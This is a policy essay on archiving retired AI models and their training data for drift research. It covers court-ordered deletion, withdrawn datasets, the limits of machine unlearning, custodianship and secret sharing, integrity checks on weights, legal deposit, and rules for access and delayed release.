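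One example in the guidelines is more favourable to archives. A research institute studies the history of a program, using a record of who wrote each part. A developer who has changed his first name asks the institute to delete an entry that shows his old name. The institute may refuse, because the research has to show who was involved at each point. By the same reasoning, a study of how one ministry's website changed would have a stronger claim to keep an official's name than a general archive that might be useful some day. The guidelines could still change, since the EDPB invited comments on them until 25 June 2026, according to MLex's *Input sought on EU guidelines for science data processing* (2026).

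### What regulators and courts have required companies to delete

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a European regulator that finds a model was trained unlawfully can order the developer to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The penalty must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

American regulators have already required companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. The order covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. A 2021 settlement gave the photo-storage company Everalbum ninety days to destroy its affected models, according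 to the law firm Mintz (2024). An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre covers three cases from 2023, two of them against Amazon businesses.

| Case | What the company had to delete | Trained models included? |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Data collected from Facebook users and anything derived from it | Yes, as "algorithms or equations" |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Certain users' photos and face data, and models developed from illegally collected data | Yes |
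| Edmodo, an education company, 2023 | Models and algorithms developed from pupils' data | Yes |
| Ring, Amazon's security cameras, 2023 | Data products derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed | Yes |
| Amazon, children's data, 2023 | Children's data, location data and other voice recordings | Not listed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Books from two pirate libraries and copies of those files | No |

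None of the FTC cases in the table involved a large general-purpose language model. If a regulator applied the Cambridge Analytica wording to one, a single source of improperly obtained data could require deletion of the whole model and any later model derived from it.

Companies sometimes delete more than an order requires. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The FTC's 2026 settlement with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, forbids them to misrepresent how they handle data, but it didn't accuse Clarifai of anything. Clarifai still deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai didn't say how long the models had been in use, and outsiders now can't test what they did.

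Authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement over books it had downloaded from the pirate sites Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge William Alsup held that the company could train on books it had bought lawfully, but that "creating a permanent, general-purpose library was not itself a fair use" of pirated copies (quoted in JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). A custodian therefore can't assume that a preservation purpose would excuse a collection of pirated books.

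The settlement, which received final approval in July 2026, requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them. Anthropic must do this within 30 days after final judgment and confirm it in writing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Piracy Monitor's *Authors win piracy case against Anthropic AI* reports that the duty is subject to court orders and other legal obligations to preserve evidence, so some copies may survive for a time.

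Claude's weights are not on the list. The authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser write in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic certified that it hadn't used the files in any commercial model. If that is right, drift researchers should lose little when the files are destroyed, because the books can't have influenced the answers of any version of Claude that the public used.

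Regulators and litigants are also demanding deletion in new kinds of cases. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* notes that the FTC first used this remedy on models built from unlawfully collected data, and that others have since adopted and broadened it. In 2023, the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial-recognition algorithms after the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. If a court agreed, it would have to decide whether a sealed research copy could be kept.

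### Withdrawn datasets

Some datasets contain material that nobody should have collected. In 2019 IBM released nearly a million annotated photos of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without the explicit consent of the photographers or the people pictured, to help make facial recognition less biased (Price, 2019, *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*). A programmer also published 40,000 photos from the dating app Tinder. More than 300 people downloaded them within three days (Identity Theft Resource Center, *40,000 Tinder Photos Stolen to Create Facial Recognition Database*), and taking the file down could not have recovered those copies.

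The most serious case is LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, withdrew it. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists supplied by child-protection organisations and the Stanford team. Because the lists used hashes and web addresses, LAION's staff could identify the links without examining the images.

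The historical importance of LAION-5B doesn't justify keeping the child sexual abuse images found in it. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, even in a locked archive, and each further copy or viewing harms the victim again. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset, which is a good reason to record what happened, but historians can learn from documents how the images entered the dataset, how many there were and which models were trained on it.

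Photos of people who did not consent, but which are legal to hold, are a harder case. A researcher might need some of them to prove that a company's system worked badly for people with darker skin. A custodian could ask the people pictured for permission or keep a small sample under strict control. It does not need to keep a million photos of faces only because they were in the original dataset.

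### Choosing between deletion and retention

| Option | What researchers can still do | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full deletion | Use only the results they already have | Nobody can check those results against the original |
| Redaction | Search and count the remaining text | The corpus is no longer exactly what the model learned from |
| Sealed retention | Everything, once someone grants access | Theft is possible, and the law may forbid keeping the material at all |
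| Hashes and documentation | Recognise the original and study why it was withdrawn | Nobody can ask new questions of the material |

A custodian should keep only documentation of abusive images, and leave any hash matching to organisations with the legal authority to do it. Redaction suits most requests about personal data in a corpus, because the rest of the text stays useful. Sealing suits a model that is lawful to hold but too risky to run openly.

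Even a hash can reveal private data. If a custodian publishes the hash of a ten-digit telephone number, anyone can hash all ten billion possibilities and find the match. The hash of a whole corpus file doesn't have this weakness unless someone already knows almost all of the file.

### Can a model forget?

Redacting a corpus doesn't change a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data without discarding the model.

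The most exact way to delete examples from a trained model is to repeat part of its training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records everything that affects a training run, including the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment. To delete some examples, the system returns to a copy of the model saved before it had seen any of them, then repeats the training from there without letting those examples affect the model. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched the one from a separate run of the same procedure.

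This works only if the developer kept the records and the earlier copy, so it can't be applied to most existing models. Simply dropping the examples and closing the gaps gives different weights, because the remaining examples fall into different batches. Exact deletion can also take almost as long as the original training. If a request covers $m$ examples scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the average share of the training that has to be repeated is about

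$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

That is half for one example and 95% for 20 examples. In the test on the 2.8-billion-weight model, removing a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 seconds for the original run.

Most unlearning methods need less computation but are only approximate. They train the finished model a little further so that it stops reproducing the unwanted text. This can appear to work until someone compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning changes a typical weight in an 8-billion-weight Llama model by about 0.000001, while the permitted values are about 0.00084 apart. Only about one weight in 840 would therefore round to a different value, so compression undoes nearly all of the change.

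*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a model of the same size. Compression to four bits per weight restored "forgotten" content even in models that had passed a check at 16 bits. No single method removed the content thoroughly, preserved the model's other abilities and kept the content from returning after compression.

Newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested one on news articles and books. After compression, the score for reproducing the news articles word for word rose by 4.69 points, to only 5.79 out of 100, while the score for knowing their contents rose by 9.43 points, to 28.80. For the books, the word-for-word score barely changed, and the contents score fell by 5.42 points, to 25.48. This is progress against copying, though some knowledge of the news articles returned. An archive that runs its models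 at full precision would avoid the problem, but a thief or a later user could still compress the weights.

Even perfect unlearning wouldn't preserve the baseline, because it produces a different model. Removing articles about a drug trial might change the model's answers about that drug, and perhaps about related drugs. A later analyst who didn't know about the edit could mistake the change for drift. Further training can also have side effects. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice shifted a model's internal measure of power-seeking.

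The custodian should therefore give the altered model a new name and hash. If the law allows, it should run the same tests on both versions before destroying the original, and save the answers with any personal data removed. Researchers could then use the altered model for questions on which the two versions' answers differed by no more than random variation.

An output filter is often a better compromise for a request about one person. It can block that person's details without changing the weights, and the custodian can record which answers it altered. The details would still be in the weights, so the custodian would have to deny access to anyone who could run the model without the filter.

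## Who should hold the archive, and who should be allowed to use it?

The developer of a hosted model now decides who can use it after it is retired. The developer also sells the newer systems that a drift test would compare with the old one, so it has a stake in the result.

### The developer's conflict of interest

Suppose researchers ask OpenAI to restore GPT-4o so they can check whether its successors flatter users less. Families are suing the company over that model, and a large improvement would look good in court and in the press. OpenAI would also choose which version of GPT-4o to restore. Almost any successor would look better beside the flattering April 2025 update than beside the March version, so OpenAI could bias the result without altering a file or saying anything untrue.

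A developer can also refuse an awkward request, take a year to answer it, or restore the model with a different system prompt. Companies have similar reasons to make their financial accounts look better than they are, which is why outside auditors check them.

But developers aren't always hostile to this research. Anthropic lists the loss of research on past models among the downsides of retiring them. A developer has the engineers and hardware to restore a model, and knows which filters and settings it originally ran with. Outsiders need the developer's help to restore a model as it originally ran, but the developer shouldn't hold the only copy.

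### Five possible custodians

| Custodian | Independence | Security | Money | Expertise | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Poor | Good, since it already guards newer models | Ample while business is good | Best at running the model | A buyer may keep or delete the weights |
| National library or archive | Good | Untested for valuable weights | Steady but tight | Strong on preservation, weak on running models | Survives |
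| Government safety body | Free of the developer but not of politicians | Probably good | Depends on the government | Strong on testing | Survives, but may get a new mission |
| Independent trust | Good, unless developers fund it | Must build its own | Uncertain without an endowment | Must hire | Survives if it has its own money |
| Group of universities | Fairly good, though many take AI companies' money | Varies by member | Mostly grants, which end | Strong on research | Survives, even if one member leaves |

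Libraries have the longest record of keeping things. Doiel (2026), in *Libraries and Archives, a Natural Home for Language Models*, argues that their tradition of public service also suits them to creating and curating models, but admits that libraries are short of money and that AI companies' bots are already overloading their websites. Security is also a concern, because attackers stole about 600 gigabytes of files from the British Library in October 2023. The attack also disrupted the collecting of electronic publications, according to the National Library of Scotland's *Legal deposit explained*.

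In a 2023 talk published by the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for archives, the speaker doubted that a repository could get enough control over a commercial AI system, or enough documentation, to preserve it. The speaker's example was GPT-4, whose technical report left out even the model's size. The speaker thought the usual preservation methods would work only for a small, self-contained system with precise and stable requirements. A library that received the weights and the files described earlier would have something much closer to such a system, but it couldn't get them unless the developer cooperated or a law required it.

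Government safety bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, already test unreleased models, so they have relevant staff and some experience protecting confidential material. But they are a poor choice as sole custodian because some drift concerns politics. In 2025, for example, the US government removed mention of human causes from the EPA's page on climate change. A body answerable to the same president might find it hard to approve a study of whether chatbots' answers had changed in the same way.

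The Internet Archive is the closest thing to an independent trust that exists now. Its record is more encouraging on independence than on safety, since hackers obtained the details of about 31 million user accounts in 2024. Publishers have also successfully sued it for lending scanned books. A trust for AI models would need enough money to survive a lawsuit. If developers funded it, they should pay in advance so that they couldn't withhold the money after an unwelcome study.

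Universities have shown that they can act together. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material* reports that the University of Virginia and 11 others made a voluntary 12-month commitment on how to handle AI companies' requests for archival material. That is very short for an archive, and CLOCKSS is a better precedent. Libraries and publishers run it jointly. It keeps copies of academic journals at a dozen libraries around the world and opens a journal to everyone if no publisher offers it any more.

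It makes sense to divide the job, because each candidate is weak at something important. The developer could keep one copy, while a national library and a university each stored an encrypted one. A trust could decide who gets access. The remaining problem is who holds the key to the encrypted copies, and cryptographers solved that in 1979. Write the key as a number $K$, choose $a$ and $b$ at random, and draw the curve

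$$f(x) = K + ax + bx^2$$

Each of the five custodians receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore $K$, its height at $x=0$. For every possible key, there is a curve that passes through any two custodians' points, so two custodians who conspire learn nothing about $K$. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) The developer could not open the encrypted copies alone or stop three other custodians from opening them, and the copies could still be opened if any two custodians were lost.

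### How an auditor could check that a model is the original

A developer that wanted to hide drift could retrain the old model to agree with the new one. Outsiders can detect this if the developer published a hash of the weights at release, somewhere it can't later edit. Before each test, the auditor hashes the stored file and checks that the result matches the published hash. The developer should also hash the tokenizer, chat template and system prompt.

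A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer registered it. *Proof of Retention*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a developer could register a file of zeros and keep that. It therefore proposes that an outside auditor confirm that the registered file is the real model. While the model is still in service, the auditor could load the file and compare its answers with those the public is getting. If the model has already been retired, the auditor has only saved conversations to compare with, and a slightly altered model might pass.

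The company would then regularly prove that it still had the file. In a simple version, the auditor registers a hash of every small block of the file and later asks for blocks chosen at random. If a fraction $f$ of the blocks is missing, the chance that $k$ requests all miss the gap is

$$(1-f)^k$$

If 1% of the file is missing, 459 spot checks reduce the chance of overlooking the loss to about 1%. The method the post recommends also reveals nothing about the weights, so it needs no second copy and is safer than giving the file to someone else. But it can only expose a loss, not prevent one. If the company deletes the model or goes bankrupt, the proofs stop and the baseline is gone. Spot checks can also miss a small deliberate edit, so the auditor still has to hash the whole file before a drift test.

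The auditor must also check that the answers come from the file, because a company could show the auditor the right weights but send the questions to another model. Watching the company load the model helps, but running an independent copy is better.

*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (Tian, 2026) shows how useful public hashes and copies can be. Tian asked seven open-weight models to rate humans and AI systems on eight qualities, such as creativity and trustworthiness. The company hosting the models withdrew all seven between 15 July and 26 August 2026, before the journal's reviews arrived. Tian downloaded the weights from another site, ModelScope, and checked that every file matched the hashes on Hugging Face. The new average ratings for the eight qualities had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals. Tian couldn't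 reproduce the set-up exactly because the original host had never documented all its settings, but the hashes made it possible to check which models were being tested without relying on a company's word.

Escrow can keep a model available after its vendor fails, which a proof of retention can't do. *What is AI escrow?*, a page by Codekeeper, which sells the service, describes a neutral agent that holds a model's weights, prompts and settings and releases them if the vendor fails or stops supporting the system. Customers buy escrow to keep their own software working, so a contract for an archive would need to name the archive as a recipient and treat the model's retirement as a reason for release. The agent should also test that the deposit runs, since it might lack the tokenizer.

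The contract has to cover everyone with rights in the model. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that a bankrupt company often controls only its own modifications to a model, while someone else owns the underlying model. An archive that made an agreement only with the bankrupt company could end up with just the modifications.

### Could legal deposit cover AI models?

Legal deposit would make preservation compulsory. Legal deposit laws require publishers to supply designated libraries with whatever they publish. The National Library of Scotland's *What is legal deposit?* lists six such libraries in the UK and Ireland. Because the duty applies regardless of a book's perceived importance, nobody has to predict what historians will want.

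France's *Law No. 92-546 of June 20, 1992, on Legal Deposit* covered software, databases, and "expert systems and other artificial intelligence products". Vayssade's *Les documents informatiques* quotes the culture minister arguing, while the government was preparing the law, that society's memory required the preservation of some computer publications. But publishers had to deposit these products only if they distributed them on a physical medium, so GPT-4, which users reach through a website, would not have qualified. In 2006 France extended legal deposit to material published online, but the weights of a hosted model are not published.

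Several features of legal deposit would suit models. The duty to deposit begins at publication, the publisher supplies the copy, and the library can restrict how people use it. The National Library of Scotland, for example, lets people read electronic deposits only on its premises. A similar rule for models would let researchers query GPT-4 in a reading room without letting them take a copy away.

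A legislature would still have to write new rules for hosted models:

- **What triggers the duty.** Offering a model to the public would have to count as publication, perhaps above a certain number of users in the country.
- **What counts as an edition.** The name gpt-5-chat-latest covered a changing series of models, and Grok's prompt sometimes changed for only a few hours. The law could require every released set of weights and a dated record of every prompt.
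- **What the developer must supply.** The deposit should include the supporting files and some reference answers as well as the weights.
- **Who is liable.** The library would need protection if the model reproduced a copyrighted book or someone's personal data, and the developer would need compensation if the library leaked its weights.

Requiring developers to deposit weights could also face a legal challenge in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the government couldn't demand free copies of books from Valancourt Books, a small publisher, because that would take its property without compensation. A developer could make the same argument about weights that cost a hundred million dollars to train. Congress could try to avoid the problem by paying for deposits or making them a condition of government contracts. A developer might withdraw its product from a smaller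 country rather than hand over the weights, so several countries would do better to act together and accept one shared deposit.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the researcher receives | Drift research it permits | What remains impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Dates, prompts, hashes, test reports and saved answers | Checking which model was in service, reanalysing old answers | Asking anything new |
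| Questions run by the custodian | Raw answers, and perhaps token probabilities | The full test battery, null tests, rewording questions | Examining the model's internals |
| Supervised use in a secure facility | The running model and its corpus, but no copy to take away | Checking hashes, tracing claims in the corpus, measuring internal activity, retraining copies to calibrate a test | Sharing the weights with critics |
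| Downloadable weights | A permanent copy | All tests of the model, and anyone can repeat them | Recalling the model |

The second level is enough for most drift tests. Kaplan's method of training copies by known doses would need the third, and so would the classifier that used a model's internal activity to recognise outdated facts. Downloading adds little to what one team can test, but it lets rival teams check that work without asking permission.

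People have already written rules for deciding who may use withdrawn datasets. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) examined six criticized image and video datasets and found that their creators had mostly withdrawn them badly. Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, in 2019 without an explanation on its website. Less than two months later, someone uploaded a copy elsewhere, and researchers went on to use the data hundreds of times in published papers. Of the withdrawn datasets, only Tiny Images came with a request to delete existing copies.

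Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone withdrawing a dataset should publish a report giving the reasons, a plan for limiting harm, a timetable, an appeals process and rules for later access. Conferences would check that new papers didn't use withdrawn data without permission. In their invented example, a laboratory withdraws six million photos of faces but keeps a sealed copy. Researchers may use it to audit systems trained on the photos, but not to train new facial-recognition systems. This rule suits a drift archive well because access depends on the intended use rather than the prestige of the researcher's institution.

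In this example, the laboratory hears appeals against its own decisions, which is a weakness. Luccioni and colleagues also suggest a central register of withdrawn datasets, run by a leading conference or professional body, with a permanent identifier for each dataset. An archive of models could use the same system, so that a paper's reference to a retired model would lead readers to the model's hash, custodian and access rules.

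*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) covers requests to use archival collections in AI systems. Its main rule is "No access without control." A system that looks up documents while leaving them with the archive is generally acceptable, because the archive can disconnect it. Training a general-purpose model on them is not, because nobody can reliably remove the documents from the model afterward. Lo's essay *Memory Without Origin* (2026) argues that requests to train on a collection need a higher standard of justification than ordinary requests for access.

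The same distinction works for archived models. A custodian can stop running someone's questions through a model at any time, but can't recall a downloaded copy. The custodian should also be suspicious of a request for millions of answers, because a company could use those answers to train a competing model.

For corpora, Lo's rule could prevent some useful research. Answers from a vintage model trained on unpublished letters usually couldn't be traced to a particular letter, so the protocol would block the model by default if researchers wanted to release it widely. Most of the 1913 model's sources would probably be exempt, because the rule doesn't cover public-domain material with no donor or ethical restrictions. Under the protocol's "Right to Stop", an archive can also demand the destruction of a model trained mainly on its collections. If researchers were using that model as a baseline,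 they would lose that evidence. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) objects that "control" is the wrong framework for libraries and archives. That objection is persuasive for old texts that harm nobody, but weaker for a model that could encourage a vulnerable user's delusion. A drift archive should reserve the right to stop access for misuse, but give up any right to stop it because of a study's findings.

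### One request from submission to publication

Suppose a developer retires a model in March 2027. Five years later, historians and statisticians at a public university ask a trust to compare the model with its successor, which is still in service. They suspect that the successor presents contested historical claims, such as those about the atomic bombings, as settled.

The team fills in a form based on the one in Lo's *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (2026), which covers the purpose, the material, where the processing will happen and whether anything will leave the institution's control. They submit 600 questions and a plan for analysing the answers. The trust publishes a hash of both documents, so that the team can't quietly change them after seeing the results, but keeps the questions secret. The team wants the custodian to run the questions, and wants supervised access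 to the model's internal activity.

A panel of five decides within 30 days. Its members are an archivist, a statistician, a security specialist, a privacy lawyer and a historian from another university. The developer has ten days to raise concerns about security or trade secrets, but it can't vote or see the questions. The panel approves the questions but refuses supervised access because the team wants to install its own software beside the weights.

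The refusal letter gives that reason. Lo's model letter invites a revised proposal, which helps but leaves the original reviewers in charge. Here the team can also appeal within 30 days to three people who took no part in the decision and who must answer within 15 days. Both periods match those in Luccioni and colleagues' example. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes rules for withdrawing AI tests, adds that appeals should allow a partial remedy. The appeal panel grants one by letting the custodian's engineers inspect the team's software and run it themselves, with the team receiving only summary measurements.

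The custodian checks the old model's hash and confirms that the model still reproduces its saved answers. The custodian then asks it each question ten times with a plain prompt and ten times with the original system prompt, for 12,000 answers in total. That same week, the team asks a dated version of the successor the same questions. The successor's developer can now see the questions, but it can't change the archived model, and the team already has the successor's answers.

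For every run, the custodian logs the time, the model's hash, the software and hardware, the settings, the prompt and the raw answer. A public log records who made each request, what they asked to do, who reviewed it, what the panel decided and why. The University of Virginia Library offers a partial precedent. It says institutions that sign its statement can see an anonymised ledger of AI training requests. A public log would be better for a drift archive because outsiders could check whether the archive refused critics more often than supporters.

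Running the old model for 16 hours at the earlier rate of $64 an hour costs $1,024, and 20 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour add $2,000. The team pays this and the successor's ordinary API charges from its grant. Vale quotes Johnson and Obradovich as saying that users should fund the monitoring of old models as well as access to them. That is reasonable for a company, but a local newspaper may not have $3,000 to spare, so the trust waives the fee for applicants who can't afford it. A levy on developers covers the waivers and the archive's fixed costs.

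The team re-asks every question whose answer changed. The successor still takes a side on 90 questions that the old model usually called disputed, and the reverse happens on 15. Outside historians find new scholarship that justifies 30 of the 90 changes. The team reports the other 60 as probable drift and publishes the questions, the analysis and the historians' reasons.

Before publication, the custodian has 14 days to remove personal data or dangerous instructions from the raw answers, but it can't ask for changes to the conclusions. The developer sees the paper at the same time and may publish a reply. If the team had found no drift and lost interest, the trust would have released the results itself after two years, since publishing only alarming findings would be misleading.

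### Should old weights become public after a fixed delay?

Even a fair panel can be slow or timid, and a trust can fail. If the law required every model's weights to be made public ten years after retirement, researchers would eventually not need permission, and copies would exist in so many places that no single failure could destroy the baseline. Commercial secrets lose much of their value in ten years. The delay would also give developers time to finish lawsuits and prepare for publication. OpenAI used a much shorter delay for GPT-2 in 2019, when it released progressively larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse.

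Government records are an imperfect precedent for archiving models. UK departments must by law transfer their records to archives after 20 years, according to Canning and Jaillant (2025) in *AI to review government records*, but archives can keep sensitive records closed. Archivists can also black out a name in a letter and release the rest, which nobody can reliably do with a model's weights. Releasing weights after 20 years could therefore expose private information about living people, since someone whose medical details a model memorised in 2026 may well be alive in 2046.

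Delaying a model's release doesn't always make it safer. Frettoli argues that as running and adapting models gets cheaper, groups can use old downloadable models that they couldn't have exploited at release. A model that needs four servers today might run on a cheap desktop computer in 2040. The argument is weak if those groups can already download better models. But if governments have restricted powerful open models in the meantime, releasing an archived model automatically could undo the restriction.

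A fixed date might also encourage developers to delete models just before it arrived. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to deposit each model with an independent custodian when they release it, well before they have a reason to delete it.

Setting a date to review each model is therefore safer than setting a date to release it. Five years after a model's retirement, the custodian could test whether it was still more dangerous than models anyone could already download, and how easily people could extract personal data from it. If both risks were low, the custodian would publish the weights. Otherwise, it would publish its reasons for waiting and repeat the review every two years. Under this policy, the custodian could release a small model trained on public-domain books at the first review, but might keep GPT-4o in the reading room for decades.
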